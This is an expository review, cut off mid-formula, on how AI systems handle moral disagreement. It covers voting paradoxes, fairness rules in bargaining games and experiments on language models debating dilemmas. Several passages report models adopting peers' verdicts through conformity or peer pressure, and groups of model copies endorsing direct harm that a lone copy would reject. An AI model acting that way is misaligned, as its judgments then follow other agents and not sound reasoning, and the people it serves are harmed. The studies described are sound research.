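The hospital could also let the group leave some questions undecided. With three questions, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for any collective judgment guarantees consistency, and for three machines that means unanimity. The machines here aren't unanimous on any question, so they reach no verdict, and what happens to the patient depends on the hospital's default.

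The remaining option is to hope that such a pattern of votes never occurs. List has shown that majority voting works for an odd number of voters if they can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. The majority then always agrees with the voter in the middle. Machines with similar training might often vote this way, but a hospital couldn't count on it.

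### Fair compromise or moral truth

The best procedure also depends on what the hospital wants from the vote. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways for an AI system to deal with moral disagreement among people. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution, the more political approach, looks for an outcome that is fair or acceptable to the people who disagree. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about what is morally true.

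In non-moral disagreements, it is usually obvious whether to treat people's opinions as evidence or look for a compromise. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about whether it is open. If Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, and they need a compromise. But suppose Emma thinks she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred disagrees. Robinson assumes that there is a fact about who is right. Giving away half the money might be a fair compromise, but if Emma is right, it might also be wrong.

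A moral solution would avoid this problem if everyone could accept the same principles. Robinson considers proposals based on human rights, on consequentialism, and on what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. These may reduce disagreement but are unlikely to end it. Even people who all accepted consequentialism would probably disagree about which version to use, and Shulman and colleagues made the same argument about machines.

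In the hospital vote, an epistemic solution can give a very different result from a simple count. Suppose each machine is right about each condition 80% of the time, the machines' errors are independent, and each condition had a 50% chance of being true before the vote. Two yes votes and one no vote then make a condition 80% likely. If the conditions are independent of each other, there is a 64% chance that both are true. The evidence suggests that overriding the refusal is probably right, although two of the three machines voted against it.

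The hospital might still respect the refusal. There is a 36% chance that at least one condition fails, which would make overriding the refusal wrong. If wrongly overriding a refusal is twice as bad as wrongly respecting one, that 36% chance outweighs the 64% chance that respecting it is wrong. Robinson argues that moral risk should also guide the choice between moral, compromise and epistemic solutions.

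### Counting views takes moral choices too

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that basing a machine's ethics on people's combined opinions moves the moral choices rather than removing them, often to where they are harder to see. Somebody has to decide whose views count, how to record and weigh them, and which procedure to use. The paper includes Jiminy, which Slavkovik helped design, among the attempts to solve the problem by combining people's views.

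Similar choices arise when a single machine weighs different moral considerations. Baum and Slavkovik describe a platform deciding whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous war picture of a naked child. In their simplified scoring, removing the post gets one point, for protecting children. Leaving it up gets two, because the photograph is in the public domain and historically important. If an act needs two points in its favour, the platform may only leave the post up. If a single point against an act rules it out, the platform may do neither.

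A machine that is unsure which moral theory is correct can give each theory a probability, multiply this by the value the theory assigns to an act, and add up the results. In the earlier case, the single intensive care bed would raise the man's chance of survival by 60 points and the woman's by 30, but would give him 6 expected years of life and her 12. If a machine is 60% confident that it should count lives and 40% confident that it should count years, it needs an exchange rate to add the two. If ten years are worth one life, the woman scores 0.66 and the man 0.60, so she gets the bed. If forty years are worth one life, the man scores 0.42 and the woman 0.30, so he gets it. The result depends on how many years the machine treats as equal to a life, although the method was meant to avoid a choice between lives and years.

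Some decisions may not be suitable for a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that certain choices belong to particular individuals, although Sen also showed that this principle can conflict with other reasonable requirements on collective decisions. Refusing medical treatment is an obvious candidate for a choice that belongs to the individual. If the patient has the capacity to decide, the refusal should stand no matter how many machines object. But the machines may still have to judge whether the patient has that capacity, and they can disagree about that too.

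### From people to machines

Robinson writes about disagreement among people whose views are an input to an AI system, as do Baum and Slavkovik. None of them discusses machines that disagree with each other. List and Pettit's examples are also human groups, but their theorem applies fully to machines because it depends only on the pattern of votes. Somebody still has to choose who votes and how to count the votes, whether the voters are people or machines.

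The case for compromise changes more when the parties are machines. A fair compromise between Emma and Fred shows respect for both of them, but a machine without interests of its own isn't wronged when it loses a vote. Compromise between such machines is still worthwhile if it is fair to the people they act for, or if the losing machine would otherwise obstruct the decision.

Treating verdicts as evidence is also riskier with machines, because they are more likely to share their mistakes. Suppose machines A and B use the same test of capacity, and A and C use the same model of the treatment. The two yes votes on each condition then contain no more information than one, and the no vote cancels them out. The probability of each condition returns to 50%, and the probability that both are true falls from 64% to 25%. Language models can also adopt a verdict because others in their group gave it,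 which has a similar effect.

List and Pettit find anonymity, the condition that every voter has an equal vote, compelling for people, but it is easy to exploit when the voters are software. An owner can win by running a thousand copies of a machine. The hospital could prevent this by giving each owner one vote, but an owner could then set up more companies, so somebody would have to decide which of them count.

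## Two impartial agents that fail to cooperate

A vote works only if all the machines follow the same procedure. Two companies that train their systems separately may never have agreed on one, and their systems may first interact during a negotiation. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when each system follows a different fair rule.

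Earlier research on cooperation between learning machines mostly used games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, so the main obstacle is selfishness. Stastny and colleagues studied games with several cooperative outcomes that favour different agents. Earlier that year, stefan.torges (2021) had argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning each AI system would not be enough to prevent a catastrophic bargaining failure between them.

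### One game, three fair answers

In the paper's simplest example, two agents each choose B or S at the same time. The letters stand for Bach and Stravinsky, after a standard game about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose B, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. They could also choose between B and S by flipping a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

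| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Smaller share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both play S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow the coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They play differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every outcome except the mismatch is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. The sum, the smaller share and the product are all impartial, since swapping the two agents' payoffs never changes the score. Yet the sum is highest for B, the smaller share is highest for S, and the product is highest for the coin.

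Suppose agent 1 tries to maximize the sum and agent 2 tries to maximize the smaller share. Agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays S, and both get nothing. This failure doesn't require self-interest. An observer might suspect each agent of picking the rule that suits it, since B is best for agent 1 and S is best for agent 2, but they also get nothing if they trade rules. Agent 1 then plays S, giving up 2 units to help the worse-off agent, while agent 2 plays B, giving up 1 unit to increase the total.

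Neither agent can gain from a mismatch, so temptation plays no part in this failure. All three rules also rank the mismatch last.

Impartiality is more helpful in other games. If B paid (3, 2) and S paid (2, 3), the agents would be in mirror-image positions, and every impartial rule would accept a fair coin toss between the two options. If the options paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would choose (1, 11), even though agent 2 prefers it. The difficulty comes from asymmetric games in which different reasonable principles favor different outcomes. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for what results when developers separately train agents on inconsistent welfare functions. It is a moral disagreement in the sense used for the hospital systems, because the agents agree about every payoff.

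### What each rule gives up

The paper compares four of the rules economists have proposed for choosing among agreements that benefit everyone. Each rule can be stated in terms of the agents' gains, meaning how much better each agent does than it would without an agreement.

| Solution | What it chooses | Choice in this game | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum of gains | B | Independence of units; monotonicity |
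| Egalitarian | The largest possible smaller gain | S | Independence of units |
| Nash | The largest product of gains | The coin | Monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The same fraction of each agent's highest possible gain | The coin | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |

Independence of units means that the choice shouldn't depend on the scale used for each agent's payoffs. Suppose somebody measures agent 2's payoffs in a unit one-third the size, so that B gives (4, 3) and S gives (2, 6). The outcomes are the same, but the utilitarian sum now favours S, 8 to 7, and between those two outcomes the egalitarian rule, which compares the smaller shares, favours B, 3 to 2. Both rankings have reversed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still choose the fair coin. The reversal is a serious objection to the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, but only for those who doubt that one agent's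 welfare can be compared with another's.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a new option shouldn't change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose the agents get a third option, which would give agent 1 nothing and agent 2 three units. The other three solutions don't change. But agent 2's maximum rises from 2 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (3, 1.5) to (2.4, 1.8), which gives each agent 60% of its maximum. The agents could have reached that result without the third option, by using a coin weighted towards S.

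Monotonicity means that improving an option shouldn't leave anyone worse off. Suppose S now gives agent 2 four units instead of two. Maximizing the sum now selects S, so agent 1 drops from 4 to 2. The Nash solution cuts agent 1 from 3 to about 2.3, while the egalitarian solution raises both agents from 2 to 2.8. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as monotonic. It is if each agent's highest possible payoff stays the same, but here agent 2's has doubled, and agent 1 drops from 3 to 2.8.

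So a developer who wants a fair agent still has to choose which of these defects to accept, and another developer can reasonably choose differently. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares the four solutions as competing ways for two self-interested agents to choose a joint plan.

### Training apart and playing together

Stastny and colleagues presented their experiments at two workshops of the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They used two kinds of learning algorithm. In one, called LOLA, each agent is given no fairness rule but takes account of how its behaviour will affect what the other learns next.

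The other is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying whatever the other player did last. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), people often consider tit-for-tat the best strategy for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though later research complicates that view. In the version used here, researchers choose a welfare function and train a pair of cooperative policies to maximise it, along with a separate punishment policy. The agent cooperates until it detects that its partner has departed from the cooperative policy, then pushes the partner's reward as low as it can for a while. Some agents maximised the sum of both players' rewards, and others maximised that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

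The agents played four games. Two of these, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, had a single cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Either agent earns 1 point for any coin, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

The other two games were asymmetric. One was a repeated version of the B-or-S game. The other was an altered Coin Game, in which a "Cooperation coin" rewards the agents only if both step on it together, and rewards one of them more. A "Disagreement coin" can be taken only by the agent of its colour. The agents' total reward is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin. A rule that penalises inequality lets the agent that gains less take a Disagreement coin now and then.

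In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, and in cross-play it plays with one from a separate training run. The researchers scored complete failure to cooperate as 0 and the best result under any of the fairness rules in use as 1, so a pair was not penalized for settling on one rule rather than another.

In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, agents typically cooperated in cross-play as well. In the asymmetric games, scores fell slightly when the partners came from separate runs with the same welfare function, and fell sharply when their welfare functions differed. In the altered Coin Game, pairs of tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both used the sum as their welfare function and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent used which function.

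That gap probably arises because different rules do harm only when they lead to incompatible demands, which happens in only one arrangement. If the agent that gains less from cooperation penalises inequality, it takes Disagreement coins that its partner, which follows the sum, thinks it shouldn't have. If the rules are swapped, the better-off agent would tolerate those extra coins, but its partner never takes them.

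LOLA agents also failed to cooperate in cross-play in the repeated B-or-S game, although they had no explicit rule to disagree about. Some training runs settled on B and others on S, so chance differences in training can prevent cooperation just as differences in principle can.

The comparison is imperfect. The researchers discarded tit-for-tat agents trained on the sum if they learned to play S instead of B. In the altered Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents were egalitarian, so the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". These pairs showed little extra failure.

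### Mistaking disagreement for defection

In the repeated B-or-S game, the tit-for-tat agents don't treat a mismatch as defection, but they don't respond to it in any other way. In the altered Coin Game, some of them do punish a partner that follows an impartial rule.

An agent that tries to maximize the sum of both agents' rewards expects its partner to join it on the Cooperation coin. When the partner takes a Disagreement coin to reduce inequality, the agent treats this as defection and punishes the partner. This resembles Robin Hood's blind judgment of Little John, except that Robin Hood imposes no penalty. The partner can then mistake the punishment for defection, since it has done nothing wrong by its own rule.

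Baumann notes that more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can stop a single defection from setting off escalating retaliation. Forgiveness may restore cooperation after a one-off mistake, but it works less well here because an agent whose standard of fairness entitles it to the coin will take it again.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two agents in a repeated game can each follow a strategy that is optimal by their own welfare function and still end up punishing each other forever. Each strategy permanently punishes any departure from fair play as that agent's welfare function defines it. The two definitions differ, so each agent's fair play triggers the other's punishment.

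### Checking before punishing

The paper's remedy is a "norm-adaptive" agent, which can follow different fairness rules (welfare functions) in different circumstances. It starts with a set of acceptable rules and plays by one of them. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different rule. If so, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes the partner only if it finds that the partner has defected.

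The random choice helps the agents avoid repeated mismatches. If both agents in the B-or-S game switched rules after every mismatch, agent 1 would move to S just as agent 2 moved to B, and they would never match. If each picks at random between the two rules, they have an even chance of matching on every attempt, so they need two attempts on average. With ten rules that all recommend different actions, they would need ten. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with many rules should favour the ones its partner is more likely to follow.

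In the altered Coin Game, making one agent flexible recovered most of what the mismatched agents had lost. When the agent that maximized the sum of payoffs could also accept a standard that penalized inequality, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91. When its partner was flexible instead, the score rose to 0.69.

The method fails if the two sets of acceptable rules don't overlap. An agent that accepts only the sum and one that accepts only the smaller share can both run the check and correctly conclude that the other isn't a defector. They still get nothing, because neither can switch to a rule the other accepts. Accepting more rules doesn't necessarily help. If agent 1 accepted the sum and the product but agent 2 accepted only the smaller share, agent 1 could try B or the coin, but agent 2 would keep playing S.

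### Flexible agents lose to rigid ones

Flexibility also has a drawback, because a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's rule. The table shows the long-run payoffs in the B-or-S game, ignoring the rounds that agents lose while they search for a match and assuming that two flexible agents settle on B half the time.

| | Agent 2 insists on S | Agent 2 is flexible |
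|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists on B | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Agent 1 is flexible | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

An owner who expects to meet a flexible agent does better by sending a rigid one. Agent 1 would then get 4 instead of 3, and agent 2 would get 2 instead of 1.5. But if both owners send rigid agents, both get nothing. The owners therefore have a new bargaining problem over whose agent will give way, with the same structure as the old one.

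Better design can't fully remove this tradeoff. Suppose agent 2's strategy supports a stable agreement on S, meaning that agent 1 can't get more than 2 by departing from the agreement. If the designers make agent 2 accommodating enough to let agent 1 have 4, agent 1 has a reason to insist on B, and the agreement is no longer stable. An agent that cooperates with more kinds of partner therefore gives some of them a chance to exploit it.

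### Known payoffs and honest partners

Stastny and colleagues assume that both agents have the same correct model of the game, including each other's payoffs. In practice, owners often have reasons to hide or misstate what they want. If agent 2's owner reported triple its true payoffs, an honest agent 1 that maximised the sum would compare (4, 3) with (2, 6) and play S. A formula that looks impartial can therefore favour the owner who exaggerates more.

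Checking for disagreement also requires telling a principled partner from a selfish one. The moves alone can't distinguish them in the B-or-S game, because agent 2 plays S whether it cares only about itself or follows the smaller share. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI agents make commitments to each other based on their values, but leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

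The paper also makes the simplifying assumptions that there are only two agents, that their owners are reasonable enough to accept a fair coin in a symmetric game, and that people write the list of fairness rules and the procedure for switching between them. The agents disagree only about welfare functions, whereas real systems might also hold different beliefs about the world.

### Do language models have fairness rules?

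The 2021 agents were simple programs that learned one game at a time. Many of today's agents run on language models, which can play a new game from a written description. These agents usually have no explicit welfare function, so researchers have to infer an agent's fairness rules from its behavior.

Different models seem to make different tradeoffs. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign a long series of tasks to a community of weaker models. Giving most tasks to the best performers raised the return on the work, while sharing them out made the community more equal. Most models favoured the return. On a scale where 1 means perfect equality, scores ranged from 0.415 for GPT-5-High to 0.637 for Kimi-K2. Threats and temptations in the prompt could shift a model towards equality.

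A single model may not have a stable rule either. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods fairly. When the models devised their own divisions, they rarely minimised inequality and more often chose a division in which nobody would prefer another person's share. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked from a menu of divisions, they consistently chose the most equal one. A norm-adaptive partner would struggle because the rule it inferred from one encounter might not hold in the next.

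### Failures without a clash of principles

Language models have trouble coordinating even when fairness isn't in dispute. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on high-stakes stories built around standard games. In 141 of the stories, two agents had to choose the same option but preferred different ones, as in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. When each model played against itself without communication, the two choices matched 47% of the time on average, about as often as two coin flips would. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, at 68%, and GPT-5 Nano worst, at 23%. Across all the games, pairing different models lowered the share of socially best choices by 6 points compared with self-play.

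Using identical agents doesn't necessarily help them cooperate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that copies of one model do well when both want the same thing, because they tend to reason their way to the same action. This similarity can hurt in games like Bach or Stravinsky, where both agents want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. If both copies insist on their own favourite, or both give way, they fail to coordinate.

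Agents can take turns when they play repeated rounds, but not all of them do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, though it coordinated better when it first had to predict its partner's move. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly over repeated rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

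Telling agents to be fair helps them agree, though not always on a good outcome. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents running on the small model Gemma 3 12B bargained over road space, one for self-driving cars and one for human drivers. They agreed in 32% of trials when both were told to be aggressive and in 99% when both were told to be fair. With the fair instruction, however, only 73% of the outcomes used the road efficiently, apparently because both agents conceded so much that they left some of the road unassigned.

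The agents' understanding of fairness also depended on the background information they had. When only the human drivers' agent was told to be fair, removing information about traffic and safety raised agreement from 55% to 70%. With that information, the agent cited slow human reactions and wide safety margins to justify its claims. It seems to have interpreted fairness as meeting its drivers' greater needs, much as the two hospital systems interpreted "need" differently.

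An equal split is an easy rule for two agents to find, but it can be wasteful when their needs differ. In the negotiations reported in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended worse than they could have. Equal splitting may also have limits, since *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents acted alike when their payoffs differed slightly but switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap grew large.

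None of these experiments pits one impartial rule against another in an asymmetric game. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closer. In it, two language models negotiated for three rounds over intensive care beds, ventilators and other resources for eight patients. One agent received texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. The final allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. But only one agent had a moral theory, and it didn't follow that theory consistently.

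### Mediators, practice and safer threats

The most effective remedy that Cobben and colleagues tried was a trusted mediator, which existed only as a description in the prompt. It privately recommends an action to each agent, using a random device whose workings both agents know. Across six models and all the games, it raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. However, their games are symmetric, and the usual welfare functions agree on the best outcome in 90% of the stories. In the asymmetric B-or-S game, somebody would have to tell the mediator how often to recommend B. The utilitarian solution is to recommend it always, the egalitarian solution never, and the Nash solution half the time.

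Stastny and colleagues hoped that future agents could discuss which principles to use. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes training models to do roughly this. Two copies of a model take on opposing personas, discuss a moral dilemma and look for a solution that benefits both, and another model scores the results. Because the copies learn together, this is closer to self-play than to negotiation between agents trained separately.

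Two members of the 2021 team have also worked on making failed bargaining less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) considers a rival that threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking an agent's owner. The owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal of preventing the rival from burning money, so that the agent responds to a threat to burn $100 just as it would to the threat of advertisements. If the rival believes this, it can threaten to burn the money instead, and the owner isn't hurt if bargaining fails. In tests on 101 scenarios, fine-tuning and a three-step prompting procedure produced the intended responses much more reliably than a simple instruction did. The technique deflects threats but doesn't choose between fairness rules, so it wouldn't help the two agents in the B-or-S game,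 which get nothing even though neither makes a threat.

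## Language models debating moral dilemmas

Agents in the B-or-S game can learn what a partner wants only by watching it play. Language models can also explain themselves, so one might persuade another. Researchers have tested this by having models discuss moral dilemmas and recording which ones change their positions. The models usually end up agreeing, but it is much harder to tell whether the arguments are the reason.

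Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. They collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025 and kept the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. For each post, a model had to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say it needed more information.

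The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from early 2025. They were instructed to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to switch to a wrong one just to reach consensus.

The debates had two formats. In simultaneous debates, each model gave a verdict and a short explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and both answered again, for up to four rounds. In sequential debates, the models took turns, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own.

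### GPT-4.1 rarely gives way

The table shows what happened when pairs of models debated simultaneously.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 66.1% | 9.4% | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

These are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those on which the models agreed from the start. Of the dilemmas on which GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict in 83% and GPT-4.1 in 9%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of 464 debates with Gemini.

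GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient toward the people who wrote the posts. In the first round it blamed only the other party in about 80% of dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. Because GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdicts, the final verdicts in its debates were similar to its opening ones.

Models that frequently change their verdicts can still fail to agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It changed its verdict in up to 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model in the study, yet 28 to 31% of its debates ended without agreement. In many of those debates, it had switched to a verdict that still didn't match its opponent's.

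### Speaking first or second

The same models behaved very differently in sequential debates. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, but only 40% did when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Gemini also tended to agree with whichever model spoke before it.

GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed on 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer. Agreement rose by more than 20 points when GPT-4.1 read Claude's answer and explanation before giving its own, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3% of dilemmas when it read them afterwards. Claude, by contrast, agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict, on 40% of dilemmas.

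Sachdeva and van Nuenen measure inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, and conformity, its tendency to adopt verdicts that other models have given. Plain agreement is easy to mistake for either, since some posts describe behaviour so bad that every model blames the same person in every round. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the language model's general leanings and last verdict, the dilemma, and how many times other models had given each verdict in earlier rounds and in the current one.

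The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 9 would, for example, raise the chance of a particular verdict from 50% to 90%.

| Model | Its own last verdict | Each matching verdict from earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

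Of the three models, GPT-4.1 had the most inertia, meaning it tended to keep its own earlier verdict, and was also the most likely to adopt a verdict it had just read. The sizes of these effects depend on how the researchers set up the statistics, but the differences between the models mostly held when they tried other setups. The two tendencies don't always go together. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1 but tended to avoid verdicts it had just read, with an odds ratio of about 0.5.

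When all three models took turns, nearly every debate reached a consensus, but the verdict could depend on the order in which they spoke. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards blaming only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

One of these debates concerns a man who refuses to take his girlfriend to Disneyland in Florida, although she calls the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini speaks first and blames the girlfriend. Claude blames nobody, and GPT-4.1 sides with Claude. Gemini keeps blaming her for another round, then blames both of them because the man could have looked harder for a compromise. In the fourth round it blames nobody. It is strange that Gemini responded to the other two by finding fault with the man, since they had argued all along that neither person did anything wrong. The change looks more like an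 attempt at compromise than acceptance of their argument.

### Shared verdicts, shared values

If the arguments persuaded the models, their reasons should have become more alike as their verdicts did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify up to five values in each explanation from a list of 48, such as "personal autonomy" or "child welfare". They divided the number of values that both debaters cited by the number that at least one cited. For example, two lists of five values with three in common score 0.43.

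In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, average scores started between 0.27 and 0.35 and rose to between 0.42 and 0.45. In debates that never reached consensus, they rose only slightly, to 0.30 or less. The final scores in the debates that reached consensus are fairly high for this measure, since a human reader and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.53 when they labelled the same explanations.

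GPT-4.1 initially cited personal boundaries and honest communication more often, while Claude and Gemini tended to emphasize empathy and constructive dialogue. When Claude or Gemini changed its verdict, it often began citing GPT-4.1's values about personal liberty as well.

Persuasion would look like this, but so would rationalisation. A model that has switched to blaming the girlfriend has to write two paragraphs about what she did wrong, and the values that fit will mostly be ones its opponent has already used. The scores would then rise whatever caused the switch. Shulman and colleagues made a similar point about people's moral theories.

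### Copies of one model change their verdict together

Discussion can shift moral verdicts even when the participants have the same values. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model talk to each other, using six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each copy rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. The copies talked for six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgement, and then each gave a private final rating.

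The clearest change came in "personal" dilemmas, which involve harming someone directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. Compared with a model on its own, the odds of a higher rating were about twice as large in pairs and about 1.8 times as large in groups of three. The difference between pairs and threes was small enough to be chance. Ratings rose for all six models, although for GPT-4.1 the rise was clear only in threes. The researchers found no significant change in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as those that involve flipping a switch.

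Groups of people shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the human shift to closer attention to consequences, but the models' shifts seemed to have various causes. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so gave the best result. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some acts with the worst overall outcome, which no utilitarian would recommend.

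If a company tests one copy of a model and finds it unwilling to endorse direct harm, three copies together could therefore still endorse it. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with six models from 2024 and early 2025, most of them small. The models rated 90 statements about sacrificing some people for others or making personal sacrifices to help strangers. Groups of six copies often gave more extreme ratings than the same model did alone.

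Erisken and colleagues also varied the groups' structure. In some, six copies of one model or six different models shared a chat and took turns for four rounds. In others, the members couldn't see each other's messages and received information about them only from a supervisor model, which tried to bring everyone to one answer. A separate judge model then read the explanations and labelled the reasons for converging.

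The judge found peer pressure in 30.7% of the relevant responses when six different models shared a chat, and in 28.5% when they communicated through a supervisor. The figure rose to 43.9% when the researchers told the supervisor to argue the members out of their first answers. The judge labelled only 0.3% of responses as flattery of the supervisor. The members instead cited one another's views, though they had only the supervisor's account of those views.

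Conformity varied widely between models. In groups of copies, the judge attributed 62.8% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's convergence to peer pressure, compared with 24.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. But these labels are based on what the models wrote, and a model can follow the group without mentioning it. In the Reddit debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a close relative of Flash-Lite, conformed strongly to earlier speakers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly did.

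### Further from human opinion

Groups of different models don't necessarily correct each other's oddities. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car must hit one group or another. The dilemmas follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered 40 million such decisions from people around the world. The models voted privately, and if they disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds.

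The models were unanimous in 36.4% of the dilemmas before debate and in 94.7% by the end. The researchers then compared the models with people feature by feature, measuring, for instance, how much more likely a group is to be spared if it consists of humans rather than animals. The average gap between the models' figures and people's was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 for the final decisions, so debate moved the models further from human opinion.

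Most of the change came from the models applying two rules rigidly. After debating, they almost always saved humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, which people do less consistently. On age and gender, where the models disagreed more at first, debate brought them slightly closer to people's choices.

Models in the minority mostly switched to the majority's view. Other things being equal, starting in the minority multiplied the odds of switching by about 27. For example, a model with a 5% chance of switching when in the majority would have a 58% chance when in the minority. Qwen3-235B had been the closest to human opinion before the debates, but it often started in the minority and switched in 34.4% of dilemmas, and its gap from human opinion nearly tripled.

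Some of this would have happened without debate. If five models each independently chose to save the humans 80% of the time, a simple majority vote would save them 94% of the time. Any procedure that turns mixed opinions into one decision tends to exaggerate the more common opinion, so comparing private votes with group decisions overstates the effect of debate. Todorov and colleagues also don't say that the groups' decisions were morally worse, since the average human answer may be wrong.

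### A thousand agents and no arguments

In all these experiments the models read each other's reasons. Other research shows agents only what the others have chosen. One such study appeared in *Science Advances* and was described in several news reports in August 2026, including Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, and Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. An earlier version of the study is De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

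The agents ran on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, none newer than 2024. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it which option each of the others currently supported, and asked it to choose again. The prompt contained no instruction to agree with other agents.

For nearly all the models, the chance P that an agent picks an option follows the formula

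P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

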